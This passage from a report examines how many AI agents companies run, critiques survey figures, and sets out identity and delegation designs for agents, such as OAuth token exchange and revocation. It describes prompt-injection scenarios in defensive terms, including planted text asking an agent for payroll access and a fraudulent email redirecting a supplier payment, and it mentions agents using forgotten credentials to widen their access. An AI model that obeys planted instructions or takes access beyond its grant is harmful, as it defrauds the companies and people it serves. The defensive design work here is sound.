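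Another answer in the survey suggests that respondents counted designs or products. In 83% of the organisations, most or all teams had adopted agents. A company with more than 1,000 employees usually has dozens of teams, so an average of 12 agents makes sense only if many teams use the same ones.

The surveys took place about five months apart, but growth over that time cannot explain the gap. Salesforce's respondents expected their number of agents to rise by 67% within two years, which would take the average from 12 to 20.

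Counting each copy of an agent separately doesn't explain the 395,000 figure either. If each of 5,000 employees had a personal copy of all 12 agents, and every copy had its own identity, the company would have 60,000 agent identities, less than a sixth of 395,000.

### Problems with the figure of 79

The people who answered Palo Alto Networks' survey probably could not have known the true number. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), which presented the previous year's results, described machine identities as mostly unknown and uncontrolled within organisations. If so, respondents must have guessed. About 86% of those in the 2026 survey were executives or senior managers, who rarely look through lists of accounts themselves. In the same survey, 54% of top executives thought their organisation was completely effective at continuously enforcing least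 privilege, while 61% of the staff who do that work disagreed.

A few very high guesses can also distort an average. If nine companies reported five agents per person and a tenth reported 745, the average would be 79. Palo Alto Networks did not publish a median or the wording of the question.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the year before. If 79 of the 109 machine identities per human are agents, only 30 are anything else. In 2025 the total was 82 per human. CyberArk did not say how many of those were agents, but companies had far fewer agents then. If almost none were, other machine identities fell by about 63% per human in one year. Companies would have had to delete nearly two-thirds of their service accounts, certificates and similar identities, or increase their human identities to 2.7 times the earlier number, and neither seems likely.

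Some respondents may have counted existing service accounts as agents once an agent began using them. Palo Alto Networks describes companies adding AI to service accounts they already had. But this would explain the change only if more than half of all the machine identities from 2025 had been recounted as agents.

The number of human identities is uncertain too. Respondents expected it to grow by 56% over the next 12 months, but very few companies increase their staff that fast. They may have included contractors, customers or extra accounts for the same employee, or they may have guessed badly. Either way, 79 agents per human identity does not necessarily mean 79 per employee.

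Respondents expected agents to increase by 85% and all machine identities by 77%. If human identities also increased by 56%, the number of agents per human would rise by 19%, from 79 to about 94. The number of machine identities per human would rise from 109 to about 124.

The cost also makes the figure doubtful. If each of the 395,000 agents used just $1 of computing a day, a company with 5,000 staff would pay about $144 million a year, or nearly $29,000 per employee. Most of the agents would have to be idle or extremely cheap to run. Respondents also said that only 40% of their agents had access to the organisation's data. That is still about 32 agents with data access per human, which is implausibly many.

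### Whether the 2025 and 2026 figures are comparable

In a company blog post, *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026), Palo Alto Networks presents the change from 82 to 109 as growth over one year. But the two surveys may have defined machine identities differently. CyberArk's announcement gave no definition. The 2026 report lists service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens and workload identities (the identities of running programs), "and now AI agents", which suggests that the category has broadened.

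Vanson Bourne also ran the 2025 survey. Its project description, *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025), says that the company keeps the scope and sample comparable from year to year, but that it and its client choose which questions to keep, adjust or replace. The description does not say what they did with the question about machine identities.

The samples also differ. The 2025 survey covered organisations with at least 500 employees. The 2026 report groups companies by revenue, starting at about $10 million, and a company with that revenue might have only 50 employees. A small technology company that runs entirely on cloud software can have far more machine identities per person than a large factory. Some of the rise from 82 to 109 may therefore come from including smaller companies.

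Other versions of the results are even less accurate. The blog post says 77% of organisations expect the ratio to keep climbing, but the report says respondents expect 77% more machine identities. The Story Thailand's *Palo Alto Networks* gives the Asia-Pacific ratio as 111 machine identities for each human worker, although the survey compared machine identities with human identities.

### Counts taken from companies' own systems

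A company can count the identities or agents in its systems instead of guessing. Entro, which sells security for non-human identities, did this for its customers in the first half of 2025. *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (Entro, 2025) found 144 non-human identities per human, up from 92 a year earlier. The analysis covered more than 27 million non-human identities, according to *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (Cabra, 2025).

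Dividing 27 million by 144 gives about 190,000 human users, roughly as many people as one very large company employs. Entro's customers had bought a product for managing non-human identities, and probably had more of them than most companies do. Entro reports that non-human identities rose by 44% while their ratio to humans rose by 56%, which is possible only if the number of humans fell by about 8%. The group of customers may have changed between the two periods.

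Entro named agents as one cause of the growth but did not count them separately. Its figures still make Palo Alto Networks' breakdown less credible. Entro's customers already had 92 non-human identities per human in early 2024, when few companies used agents, so an average of 30 identities other than agents in 2026 would be surprisingly low.

*Businesses at Work 2026* (Smith, 2026) uses platform data from Okta, which sells identity management, and reports that the number of service accounts under central management grew by 650% in a year. That increase may include old accounts that customers moved into Okta's system, so it does not show how many new accounts companies created. Okta also surveyed 261 executives, 91% of whom said their organisations used agents, but it did not report how many agents those organisations had.

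Salesforce's records of how customers use its products agree surprisingly well with its survey. OODA Loop's *Agentic AI workforce is more than doubling year on year, says Salesforce* reports that customers had an average of five agents in February 2025 and 13 in April 2026. Salesforce (2026) included only companies with active agents in every month of that period, which excludes those that gave up on agents or started late, so 13 may be too high for companies in general. It may also be too low for these customers, because the data omits any agents they ran on other companies' platforms.

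The agents' activity grew far more quickly than their number. Salesforce says that actions per customer account increased by an average of 31% a month over 15 months, roughly a 40- to 60-fold increase, while the number of agents grew only 2.6-fold. A company that tracked only the number of agents would therefore miss most of the increase in their activity.

Microsoft has far more agents. In November 2025, when it announced Agent 365, its software for managing agents, Microsoft said it had more than 100,000 agents on its own systems. VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents* later put the number at more than 500,000. Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in mid-2025, so the later figure is a little over two agents per employee. Some of the increase may be agents that Microsoft had previously missed.

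Microsoft's registry records each agent's owner, intended users and the platform it was built on, so it seems to count designs or registered agents, not every running copy. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), the registry helps administrators find unused, duplicated or ownerless agents. The same article reports that one agent, Cowork, had 58,000 active users. A registry could list Cowork once even if tens of thousands of copies were running.

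The eye-care company Alcon built over 900 agents in under a year, according to Law (2026), in *Salesforce*. Alcon has about 25,000 employees, so it had roughly one agent for every 28. The agent count comes from one of Alcon's directors. CIO Dive reports that the company uses a Salesforce product to manage its agents.

| Source | What it counts | Result | Basis | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
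| Palo Alto Networks | Agent identities | 79 per human | Survey of 2,930 security decision-makers | Sells identity security |
| Salesforce | Agents in use | 12 per organisation | Survey of 1,050 IT leaders | Sells agents and tools to manage them |
| Salesforce | Active agents on its own platform | 13 per customer | Usage records | Sells agents and tools to manage them |
| Entro | Non-human identities, including agents | 144 per human | Customers' systems | Sells security for these identities |
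| VentureBeat | Agents visible to Microsoft in its own systems | More than 500,000 | Agent registry | Microsoft sells the registry software |
| Law | Agents built at Alcon | More than 900 | Statement by an Alcon director | Alcon uses Salesforce's management software |

### Where agents already outnumber people

There is strong evidence that machine identities outnumber people in companies that rely on cloud software. Entro measured this directly, and the surveys support it too. But it was true before agents became common, and it doesn't show that agents now make up most machine identities. Of these sources, only Palo Alto Networks' survey supports the claim that they do, and its figures are hard to reconcile with the others.

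In most large companies, employees outnumber agent designs. The companies in Salesforce's survey had an average of 12 agents and at least 1,000 employees each, so there were more than 80 employees for every agent. The IT leaders who responded would not have known about every agent, but agents would outnumber staff only if these leaders had missed almost all of them. Microsoft is an exception, and some smaller technology companies probably are too.

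Running agents can outnumber staff even at a company with very few agent designs, because many copies of one design can run at once. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) describes a study by Anthropic of its own workforce, which found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the employees who directed them. For an employee with an eight-hour day, that is 48 hours of agent work, equivalent to six agents running all working day or two running around the clock.

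Anthropic makes these agents and uses them unusually heavily, so its figure shows what is possible at a company committed to agents, not what is typical of an average insurer or manufacturer. As of late 2026, there is no good estimate of how many agent instances such average companies run at once.

### Forecasts for 2028

In April 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that an average global Fortune 500 company would use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to Salesforce's average of 12. The forecast requires the number of agents to grow more than 10,000-fold in three years. At the 7% monthly growth in Salesforce's usage records, 15 agents would become about 170 over the same three years.

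Gartner may expect personal agents to become standard for office staff, which would make such a jump less strange. Fortune Global 500 companies average about 140,000 employees each. If Gartner means that list, its forecast comes to about one agent per employee in 2028, far fewer than the 79 agents per human that Palo Alto Networks reports for 2026.

Forecasts for particular groups also vary. In July 2026, Gartner predicted ten agents for every salesperson by 2028, but also that fewer than 40% of salespeople would say agents had made them more productive. Bill McDermott, chief executive of ServiceNow, which sells software for running and managing agents, predicts 2.5 agents per human in the near future (Kobie, 2026, *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*). IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that the head of McKinsey expects the firm to have as many agents as human staff.

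IDC, another market research firm, projects 1.3 billion agents worldwide by 2028, according to VentureBeat. That would be roughly one for every three workers in the world. If companies had 79 agents per person, 1.3 billion agents would cover only about 16 million people, around a tenth of the American workforce. So either IDC and Palo Alto Networks are counting very different things, or at least one of them is badly wrong.

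The supply of computer hardware limits how many agents can run at once. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated this limit for the research group Epoch AI from the number of AI chips manufacturers could make with the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory. They concluded that the hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Giving 79 such agents to each of just 10 million employees would take 790 million. Large numbers of registered agents are still possible, because an agent that isn't running needs hardly any computing power.

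### Why agents multiply and what slows them down

There are good reasons to expect more agents. They are easy to create, software suppliers include them in products, employees build their own, and agents can start sub-agents. Security specialists also recommend separate identities for agents, and companies often leave old agents in place. But none of this guarantees that agents will outnumber staff at a typical company.

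Salesforce's customers took 1.9 days on average to create an agent in April 2026, less than half as long as in February 2025. This makes it easy to try an agent for a small task. Running one still costs money, and McKinsey describes companies as "coming to grips with the costs of AI". *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes developers who cut this cost by replacing waiting agents with small scripts that wake an agent only when there is something to do.

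Employees' time is another constraint. Dominguez writes that Anthropic's agents spent 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports instead that 80% of the delays in these sessions came from waiting for a person. Either way, giving an employee more agents of this kind would often mean more agents waiting.

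Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, and added that many proposed uses did not need an agent. A company that replaces a failed agent with a fixed workflow has fewer agents but still automates the task.

Suppliers can increase the number of agents a company has without the company building any. In August 2025, Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Salesforce's respondents had an average of 957 applications, so a company with that many would have about 380 agents if 40% of them had one each. The respondents also said 70% of their existing agents were ready-made or built into other software.

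However, many employees may never use these agents, and administrators may turn them off. One general-purpose agent can also replace several specialised ones. Cowork became Microsoft's most widely used agent within weeks of its introduction, and a company that standardised on a similar agent might need fewer agent designs even as use increased.

Sub-agents could multiply fastest, since one agent can start several without a person's involvement. But most finish quickly, so the monthly total can be large even when few are running at any moment. They may also work under the parent agent's account, so they would not appear in a count of identities. Wroblewski describes a similar effect in long tasks, where an agent passes its notes to a fresh copy and then stops. Counting instances would give a total of two agents, although only one was working at any time.

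### Agents that employees build or install themselves

At Alcon, both IT staff and other employees built agents. Employees outside IT can build useful agents because they often know best which parts of their jobs to automate. But they may not know how to limit an agent's permissions, and two departments may build the same agent without realising it. Kurt Anderson, a managing director at Deloitte Consulting, welcomed wider access to these tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Governance lags agentic AI adoption in the UK, says Salesforce*. But he warned that systems built by individual employees can be insecure or unreliable, or run up large licensing bills. Deloitte helps companies introduce agents, so it stands to gain from demand for better oversight.

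Administrators can usually find a record of an agent that an employee builds on a company platform. Agents that employees install on laptops or use through outside websites are harder to find. Microsoft says that many of these agents, including copies of OpenClaw and Claude Code, run without central management. IT specialists call the use of AI tools without approval "shadow AI".

VentureBeat reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents and that nearly a third of these agents are unsanctioned. Both figures come from Microsoft, which sells software to find and block unsanctioned agents. The unsanctioned share is also unlikely to be exact, since companies can't count agents they haven't found.

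Banning employees from building agents could make the problem worse. Gartner warns that people who cannot do their work with approved tools will probably go around the controls. It recommends clear rules about who may build and share agents and which connectors they may use, and a central inventory that includes unapproved agents.

Microsoft lets employees build simple agents that pose little risk to company data, but requires more documentation for agents that have wider access or belong to a whole team. This seems better than a general ban, because it saves the detailed reviews for agents that can do more damage. It still depends on administrators noticing when an employee gives a simple agent access to more data.

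### Old agents and borrowed logins

Many companies are poor at removing machine identities they no longer need. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security* (2026) found that only 34% of organisations regularly audit service accounts and other non-human identities or replace their credentials. Cabra reports that 7.5% of the machine identities in the cloud systems Entro studied were between five and ten years old. Almost all of these must have belonged to ordinary software, but agents' accounts could last just as long.

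Software can remove some old agents automatically. Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when they leave. Agents that belong to a team remain, but the team must periodically confirm that it is still responsible for them. Microsoft also gave its customers a way to find, block or delete agents whose creators had left, according to its notice *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025). These tools help with known agents on Microsoft's platforms, but an administrator still has to decide whether an idle agent is obsolete or runs only once a year, as an agent for tax filing might.

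Better security can increase the number of agent identities without adding any agents. Palo Alto Networks advises companies to give agents their own identities instead of borrowed credentials, and sells a product that does this. If the manufacturer ran all four of its agents under one shared account, following this advice would turn one identity into four. The company would be safer, because it could cancel one agent's access without stopping the others, but a survey would record three more agent identities.

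By contrast, agents that use an employee's login add nothing to the number of agent identities, however many such agents there are. If a clerk's AI assistant opens the supplier file with the clerk's account, the file's access log shows only the clerk's name.

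## Whose authority an agent is using

Suppose that assistant also changes a bank account number in the supplier file, and the new number is wrong. The finance manager will ask the clerk about it, and the clerk may not know whether the assistant made the change. The log won't show which of them did, because the account system treats anyone or anything using the clerk's login as the clerk.

### Why staff accounts fit agents badly

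A company usually creates an account when it hires someone, sets the permissions to suit the job and closes the account when the person leaves. This works because an employee is one person whose duties change slowly.

Each instance of the mailbox agent works for about a minute, so no administrator could open and close an account for each one by hand. But if all the instances share an account, its log may not show which of them read a particular email. Agents also choose their actions at run time, so an administrator can't work out the right permissions from a job description. Agents can start sub-agents at any hour, and these need access too.

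An agent may also serve several people at once. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, and it may post them for the whole channel to see. It should use only permissions that everyone in the channel shares, but no popular protocol supported such shared agents when South wrote. The paper, by South and about 20 others, comes from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. WorkOS, which sells login software, supported South's time on it.

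*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, America's standards institute, argues that companies using AI agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate, such as shared passwords, keys that never expire and overly broad access. Remedies for these mistakes already exist, but they don't fully cover agents that choose their own actions or pass work to other agents.

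### Three ways to give the payments agent access

The manufacturer could let its payments agent log in as the finance manager, give all four agents one service account, or give the payments agent its own identity and have the manager delegate limited, expiring authority to it for each payment run.

| | Manager's login | Shared service account | Own identity with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief gains | Everything the manager can reach, including email and the power to cancel transfers | Invoices, the supplier file and transfers up to the set limit | Transfers for the approved invoices until the token expires |
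| What the log shows | The manager | The shared account | The payments agent, acting for the manager |
| How the company withdraws access | Resets the password and ends open sessions, which also locks out the manager | Cancels the shared credential, which stops all four agents | Cancels one delegation, and everyone else keeps working |

Letting an agent use an employee's login is the quickest option to set up, and NIST describes it as common. Nobody has to share a password, because an agent that runs under an employee's account on their laptop has the same access as the employee. That access is often already excessive. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 96% of respondents said that people in their organisation had access far beyond what their roles required.

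Resetting a password may not stop an attacker, because a session that is already open can keep working. In that survey, 51% of organisations included password resets or credential replacement in their procedures for identity incidents, but only 36% included ending active privileged sessions.

A shared service account at least separates the software from the staff, and it keeps working when the manager leaves. It suits a nightly backup, which does the same thing every time. But when four agents share one account, an investigator has to compare the log with each harness's records to find out which agent changed a bank account number. Revoking the account's key also stops all four agents. The manufacturer receives about 250 invoices each working day, so an administrator who only suspects that the key has leaked has a reason to delay revoking it.

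In the third arrangement, the payments agent has two kinds of credential. A lasting private key proves that it is the payments agent, and a short-lived token shows what it may do in the current run. A thief who copies only the token gains little, and if the company uses Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), the token doesn't work without a private key that the agent keeps. But an intruder who controls the machine where the agent runs may be able to use both the key and the token, and could then request more tokens. So the company has to be able to cancel the agent's identity as well as its tokens.

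The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend this kind of separate identity, with unique keys for each agent and a registry that lists them all. Systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. A registry would also help with forgotten credentials, provided someone regularly compares it with the agents actually running, as the agencies advise.

Much of the invoice workflow runs without an employee requesting it. An email triggers the mailbox agent, so the agent isn't acting on any employee's authority. It should act under its own name, and the registry should record who owns it. Logging thousands of jobs under the finance manager's name would make the log less accurate, because the manager never requested them.

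### Two names in one token

OAuth is a family of open standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an application without sharing their password. An authorisation server issues the program a token that grants the access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out how a program can trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in January 2020, well before companies had agents like these.

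The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the program receives a token that identifies only the user, so any system that reads the token treats the program as the user. The token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, which would limit what a thief could do with it, but the log would attribute the program's actions to the user. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the user and the program.

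Suppose the finance manager asks the payments agent to pay 30 matched invoices. The agent sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the manager, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server checks both, and can also check whether the manager's token lists the agent as a permitted actor in its "may_act" field. It then issues a new token with the manager in the "sub" field and the agent in the "act" field.

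The actor token is optional in the standard. If a developer leaves it out, the server can only issue an impersonation token. The payments would still go through, so the company might not notice until it needed the log.

The payments agent then starts a sub-agent to look up the suppliers' account numbers, and a second exchange gives the sub-agent its own token. The permissions and times below are examples, since each company sets its own under the standard.

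| | Manager's token | Payments agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for | – | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Current actor | Finance manager | Payments agent | Sub-agent |
| Earlier actor | – | – | Payments agent |
| Permissions | All the manager's finance work | Read the supplier file; schedule transfers for 30 invoices | Read the supplier file entries for those invoices |
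| Expires after | 8 hours | 1 hour | 5 minutes |

The sub-agent reads supplier records, which may contain text from outsiders, but it can't schedule a transfer. Someone who steals its token can look up some bank details for up to five minutes.

### Making the authority smaller at each step

South calls this narrowing "scope attenuation". A company can express it as a rule: *A*ₖ = *A*ₖ₋₁ ∩ *R*ₖ ∩ *P*ₖ. *A*ₖ is the authority of the agent at step *k*, *A*ₖ₋₁ is the authority of whoever delegated to it, *R*ₖ is what the agent requests and *P*ₖ is the most that company policy allows it. The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only the permissions found in all three sets. No agent can then receive a permission that the person at the start of the chain didn't have. For an agent that serves several people, the chain would start with the permissions they all share.

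The token exchange standard supports this rule but doesn't enforce it. A client can request a narrower token, but the authorisation server decides what to issue, so the company has to configure the server to refuse anything wider.

If an agent requests one token with several permissions for several systems, the request covers every permission at every system. An agent that requests a single token to read the invoice archive and edit the supplier file is therefore also requesting permission to edit the archive. A separate token for each system avoids this. Ordinary OAuth permissions are also coarse, often just a word such as "transfers". NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that can specify more detail, such as a transfer's amount and payee.

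The standard also limits how a company can use the history in a token. Jones and colleagues require a system that is deciding whether to allow an action to consider the token's main contents and the current actor, but not earlier actors, who are named only for information. A payment system that follows the standard couldn't reject a transfer just because the mailbox agent appeared earlier in the chain. The company would need to apply such a rule elsewhere.

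An exchange takes time because each agent has to contact the authorisation server. South describes two newer kinds of token, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting anyone. These tokens suit fast networks of agents from different companies, but the issuer may not know which copies exist, so they are harder to cancel. For a company paying 30 invoices, the central server seems better.

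### A fresh check before each transfer

At 10:15 the matching agent receives a corrected delivery note and changes one of the 30 invoices from matched to disputed. The payments agent's token still covers that invoice, so a payment system that checked permissions only at the start of the run would pay it.

Checking again at each request catches the change. Engineers usually split this check between a policy enforcement point, which is a program that intercepts each request, and a policy decision point, which is a program that decides whether to allow it. In the manufacturer's case, a gateway in front of the bank connection would hold the transfer while the decision program checked that the token was still valid, the invoice was still matched and the amount was correct. The Australian agencies recommend deciding centrally, for every request, whether the agent is still allowed to make it. As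 a separate safeguard, they recommend requiring fresh cryptographic proof of the agent's identity before each privileged action.

The gateway can also work with older systems. The bank's system may accept only one credential for the whole company and have no way to identify agents. The gateway can hold that credential without sharing it with agents, read the agent's two-name token, record both names and send the request in the format the bank accepts. The manufacturer's log would then include the manager and the agent, even though the bank's log would list only the manufacturer.

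Thirty extra checks add almost no overhead. Checking every action adds much more for an agent that makes thousands of small database queries, so a company might check only its changes and outgoing messages each time. The company must also decide what happens when the decision program is down. Refusing every payment is safer, but it makes the payment run late.

### Withdrawing authority during a task

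At 10:20 the manager hears that a fraudster has been changing suppliers' details, and cancels the delegation. Under the token exchange standard, this doesn't necessarily stop the sub-agent. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. A company that wants cancellations to reach later tokens has to build or buy that feature.

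South called withdrawing access across such chains "largely unsolved" in October 2025. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify others almost immediately that access has ended, but this helps only if every system in the chain receives the messages and acts on them.

Short expiry times limit the damage when a cancellation fails to arrive. If an agent can make a call every two seconds, a token that lasts an hour allows up to 1,800 calls after the manager's decision to cancel, and one that lasts a minute allows up to 30. Because agents work so quickly, South also suggests limiting the number of uses, for example to 30 transfers, however long the token lasts.

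The gateway could stop the payments agent at once if it checked the token with the authorisation server before every transfer. It couldn't undo transfers the agent had already scheduled, so the manager would have to cancel those separately before the bank sent the money.

Cancelling a token also leaves the agent's identity in place, so the agent can obtain another token. If the agent itself is compromised, the company needs to remove its identity and permissions from every connected system. Companies can already do this for departing employees' accounts using a standard called SCIM. In October 2025, work to extend SCIM to agents was still experimental.

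### Least privilege when nobody knows the next step

Least privilege is easy to apply to the payments agent because every run is alike. It is much harder to apply to an agent that has to find out why an invoice doesn't match its order. That agent might need the mailbox, the contract or a warehouse record, and it learns which only after reading something else. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST (2026) posed this as an open question, asking the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

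The simplest way to give an agent access is to grant every permission it might need and leave them all in place. This is called standing access, and it helps thieves because the permissions are always active. With just-in-time access, the company instead grants a permission for one task and then withdraws it. If the payments agent needs its transfer permission for two one-hour runs a week, just-in-time access cuts the time the permission is active from 168 hours a week to two.

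That may be close to an 84-fold improvement against a thief who finds a token at a random moment, but it does much less against prompt injection. A planted instruction takes effect when the agent reads it, while the agent is working and has its permissions. Just-in-time access then helps only if the injected action falls outside what the current task allows.

An agent that starts with little access can request more, but the request may be the result of a prompt injection. For example, an attacker could plant text to convince the agent that it needs the payroll file to verify a supplier. The person or system that approves the request should compare it with the original task, without relying on the agent's explanation.

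South suggests setting limits in advance to avoid constant approval requests. In one example, an analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will attract the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds. The company can't approve each one, but it can fix the total budget and the list of permitted campaigns. Another proposal is to let users describe a task in plain language and have AI translate it into exact permissions, which ordinary software then enforces. The agent stays within those permissions even if it misunderstands the task. If the translation is too broad, however, the software will enforce permissions that allow too much.

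A company can avoid part of the difficulty by separating investigation from action. The agent looking into the mismatched invoice could have wide read access but no permission to change records or send anything outside the company. It could then pass its findings to a clerk.

Limits on an agent's account work only if the agent uses no other account. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. So least privilege for agents depends partly on how well the company manages all its other credentials.

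### What companies say and what they do

In the survey by Palo Alto Networks, 90% of respondents agreed that agents should operate under least privilege. Yet on average, organisations managed only 39% of privileged access through just-in-time access or similar systems without standing privileges. Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that address this problem, concludes that most organisations still rely on standing access.

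The 39% figure may not describe agents well. When asked what counts as a "privileged identity", 84% of the survey's respondents chose a definition that covered only people, such as IT administrators or developers, and 15% chose the one that included machine identities with access to sensitive data. Many respondents were therefore probably thinking of administrators' accounts, and the figure for agents could be higher or lower.

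Respondents at 56% of organisations said they could not effectively enforce continuous least privilege for service accounts, which are used by software, across their cloud services, online applications and own servers. These organisations will have trouble enforcing it for agents too, especially if the agents use those accounts.

Executives and practitioners may disagree less than it seems about whether least privilege is fully enforced. Among top executives, 54% said it was, while 61% of practitioners disagreed. Up to 39% of practitioners may have agreed, so the gap could be as small as 15 percentage points.

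The practitioners' figure may also rest on few people. Only 1.4% of the respondents, about 41 people, were senior individual staff, and another 12.8% were managers below the senior level. Palo Alto Networks doesn't say whom it counted as a practitioner. The disagreement is believable, since practitioners see exceptions that are left out of board summaries, but the survey is weak evidence of how large the disagreement is.

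There is a similar mismatch over emergencies. Although 91% believed they could rapidly contain a compromised agent, fewer than half of organisations applied credential revocation to any of the three types of agent in the survey. Some may have other ways to stop an agent, such as shutting down its server, but a thief who had copied its token could still use it.

### Published standards and drafts

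A company that runs all its agents under one identity system can build most of the payment run with published standards. According to South, existing OAuth rules work well in that setting but may be inadequate when agents operate across companies, work for long periods without a user, or serve several people.

| Specification | Use for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Names the user and the acting agent | Published by the IETF |
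| Rich Authorization Requests | Adds details such as an amount to a permission | Published by the IETF |
| DPoP | Ties a token to the holder's private key | Published by the IETF |
| OAuth 2.1 | Updates the main OAuth rules | Draft as of February 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets a company's login system control access to outside applications | Emerging as of August 2026 |
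| Transaction Tokens | Carries the limits on a task along a chain of calls | In development as of August 2026 |
| WIMSE | Identifies programs across several systems | Emerging as of August 2026 |

The biggest gap in the published standards is in tracking the chain of actors. The 2020 standard lets a token list earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving or validating the list over several exchanges, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Products from two suppliers could therefore record the same chain differently. The paper proposes six formats, which vary in how much of the chain each system can see.

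*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) identifies a related gap. Existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token or to label each actor's type. Both documents are individual drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF, so companies shouldn't treat them as agreed standards. Such drafts lapse after about six months unless renewed, and McGuinness's first version was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

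*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) already proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login protocol built on it, so that a user could set rules in one place and apply them to many agents. Microsoft, Okta and others have since released their own identity systems for agents. South warns that these systems work together poorly, so a company may find it costly to use agents from several suppliers.

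MCP, the protocol that connects many agents to their tools, had no authentication in its first version. Its published authorisation rules now use OAuth and, according to Booth and colleagues, follow the draft of version 2.1. The rules cover the connection between the agent's software and the MCP server, but as of October 2025 they did not standardise how that server then logs in to an application such as Salesforce. If the server uses one shared key for that login, the application's log will show only the server, even if the agent's token names everyone involved.

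South also criticised the way MCP let new programs register. Any program could obtain credentials from a server automatically, without a link to a known developer or company. This made it easy to connect new tools, but left nobody to trace if a program misbehaved. One proposed remedy is for each program to publish a description of itself at a web address that the server can check.

NIST's work for companies is at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples of security systems with commercial products, published Booth and colleagues' draft concept paper in February 2026. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The proposed project would cover agents inside a company but not those from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's shopping agent.

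The centre has since released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, but not the practice guide it plans as the project's main result. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments" (SI is short for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI). In October, Booth (2026) continued the institute's series of posts on the subject with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

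In September, NIST (2026) finalised one useful part, guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They aren't specific to agents, but a company whose agents hold dozens of tokens can apply the guidelines without waiting for the rest.

### Correctly identified and still misled

Suppose the manufacturer does all of this, and the fraudulent email with a new bank account arrives. The supplier-records agent presents a valid, narrow, recently issued token and changes the account number. Every check still passes, because the agent's identity is genuine and editing supplier details is its job.

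Stronger proof of identity wouldn't prevent this attack. The Australian agencies recommend that agents also prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. The supplier-records agent could prove that too, because the planted passage changed only what the model read.

This is a serious objection to treating identity as the main defence for agents. A trusted name in the log can even delay an investigation, as in the agencies' procurement scenario. Separate identities are still useful, though. The log would show which agent changed the number and which one forwarded the request, so the company could stop those two while the others kept working. The fraudster would also have no access to anything beyond the supplier file.

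Stricter delegation can prevent some of these attacks. The supplier-records agent can act as a confused deputy because its permission to edit the file is always active. The company could remove that permission and require the agent to present a clerk's authority for each change. A stranger's email carries no such authority, so the planted passage alone could not get the file changed.

The authority would have to be specific. If a clerk gave an agent the power to update suppliers' details for an afternoon, an attacker could still misuse that power through a malicious email that arrived during those hours. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, ties approval more closely to the transaction. It uses two signed records, one for the user's general instruction and one for approval of a particular purchase. For tasks that the user has authorised in advance, the agent can produce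 the second record itself, but only if the purchase meets the exact conditions of the first.

For the supplier file, this would mean that a clerk signs a change for one named supplier and one account number, and the file rejects any other. An agent misled by a malicious email could not substitute a different number. But a clerk who believed the fraudster's story could still sign for the wrong account, and the log would correctly show the clerk's approval and the agent's action.

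## Who answers for what an agent does

The clerk's signature shows on whose behalf the agent changed the supplier file, but it doesn't establish which step went wrong or who has to bear the loss. The clerk may have been careless, or the agent that summarised the fraudster's email may have left out a detail that would have made the clerk suspicious.

A company can answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others. An investigator might find that an assistant in a shared chat channel misread an account number, but not which of the channel's five members made the request. Reid and colleagues call this a failure of principal attribution. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for.

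It is sometimes clear who is liable before anyone checks the logs. If the manufacturer sends a fraudster the €12,400 it owes a supplier, it will usually still owe the supplier that amount. But even an investigator who knows the faulty step and the person behind it may not know who will bear the loss, because the manufacturer might recover some of the money from the firm that sold it the agent, depending on their contract.

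### Finding the step that caused a wrong payment

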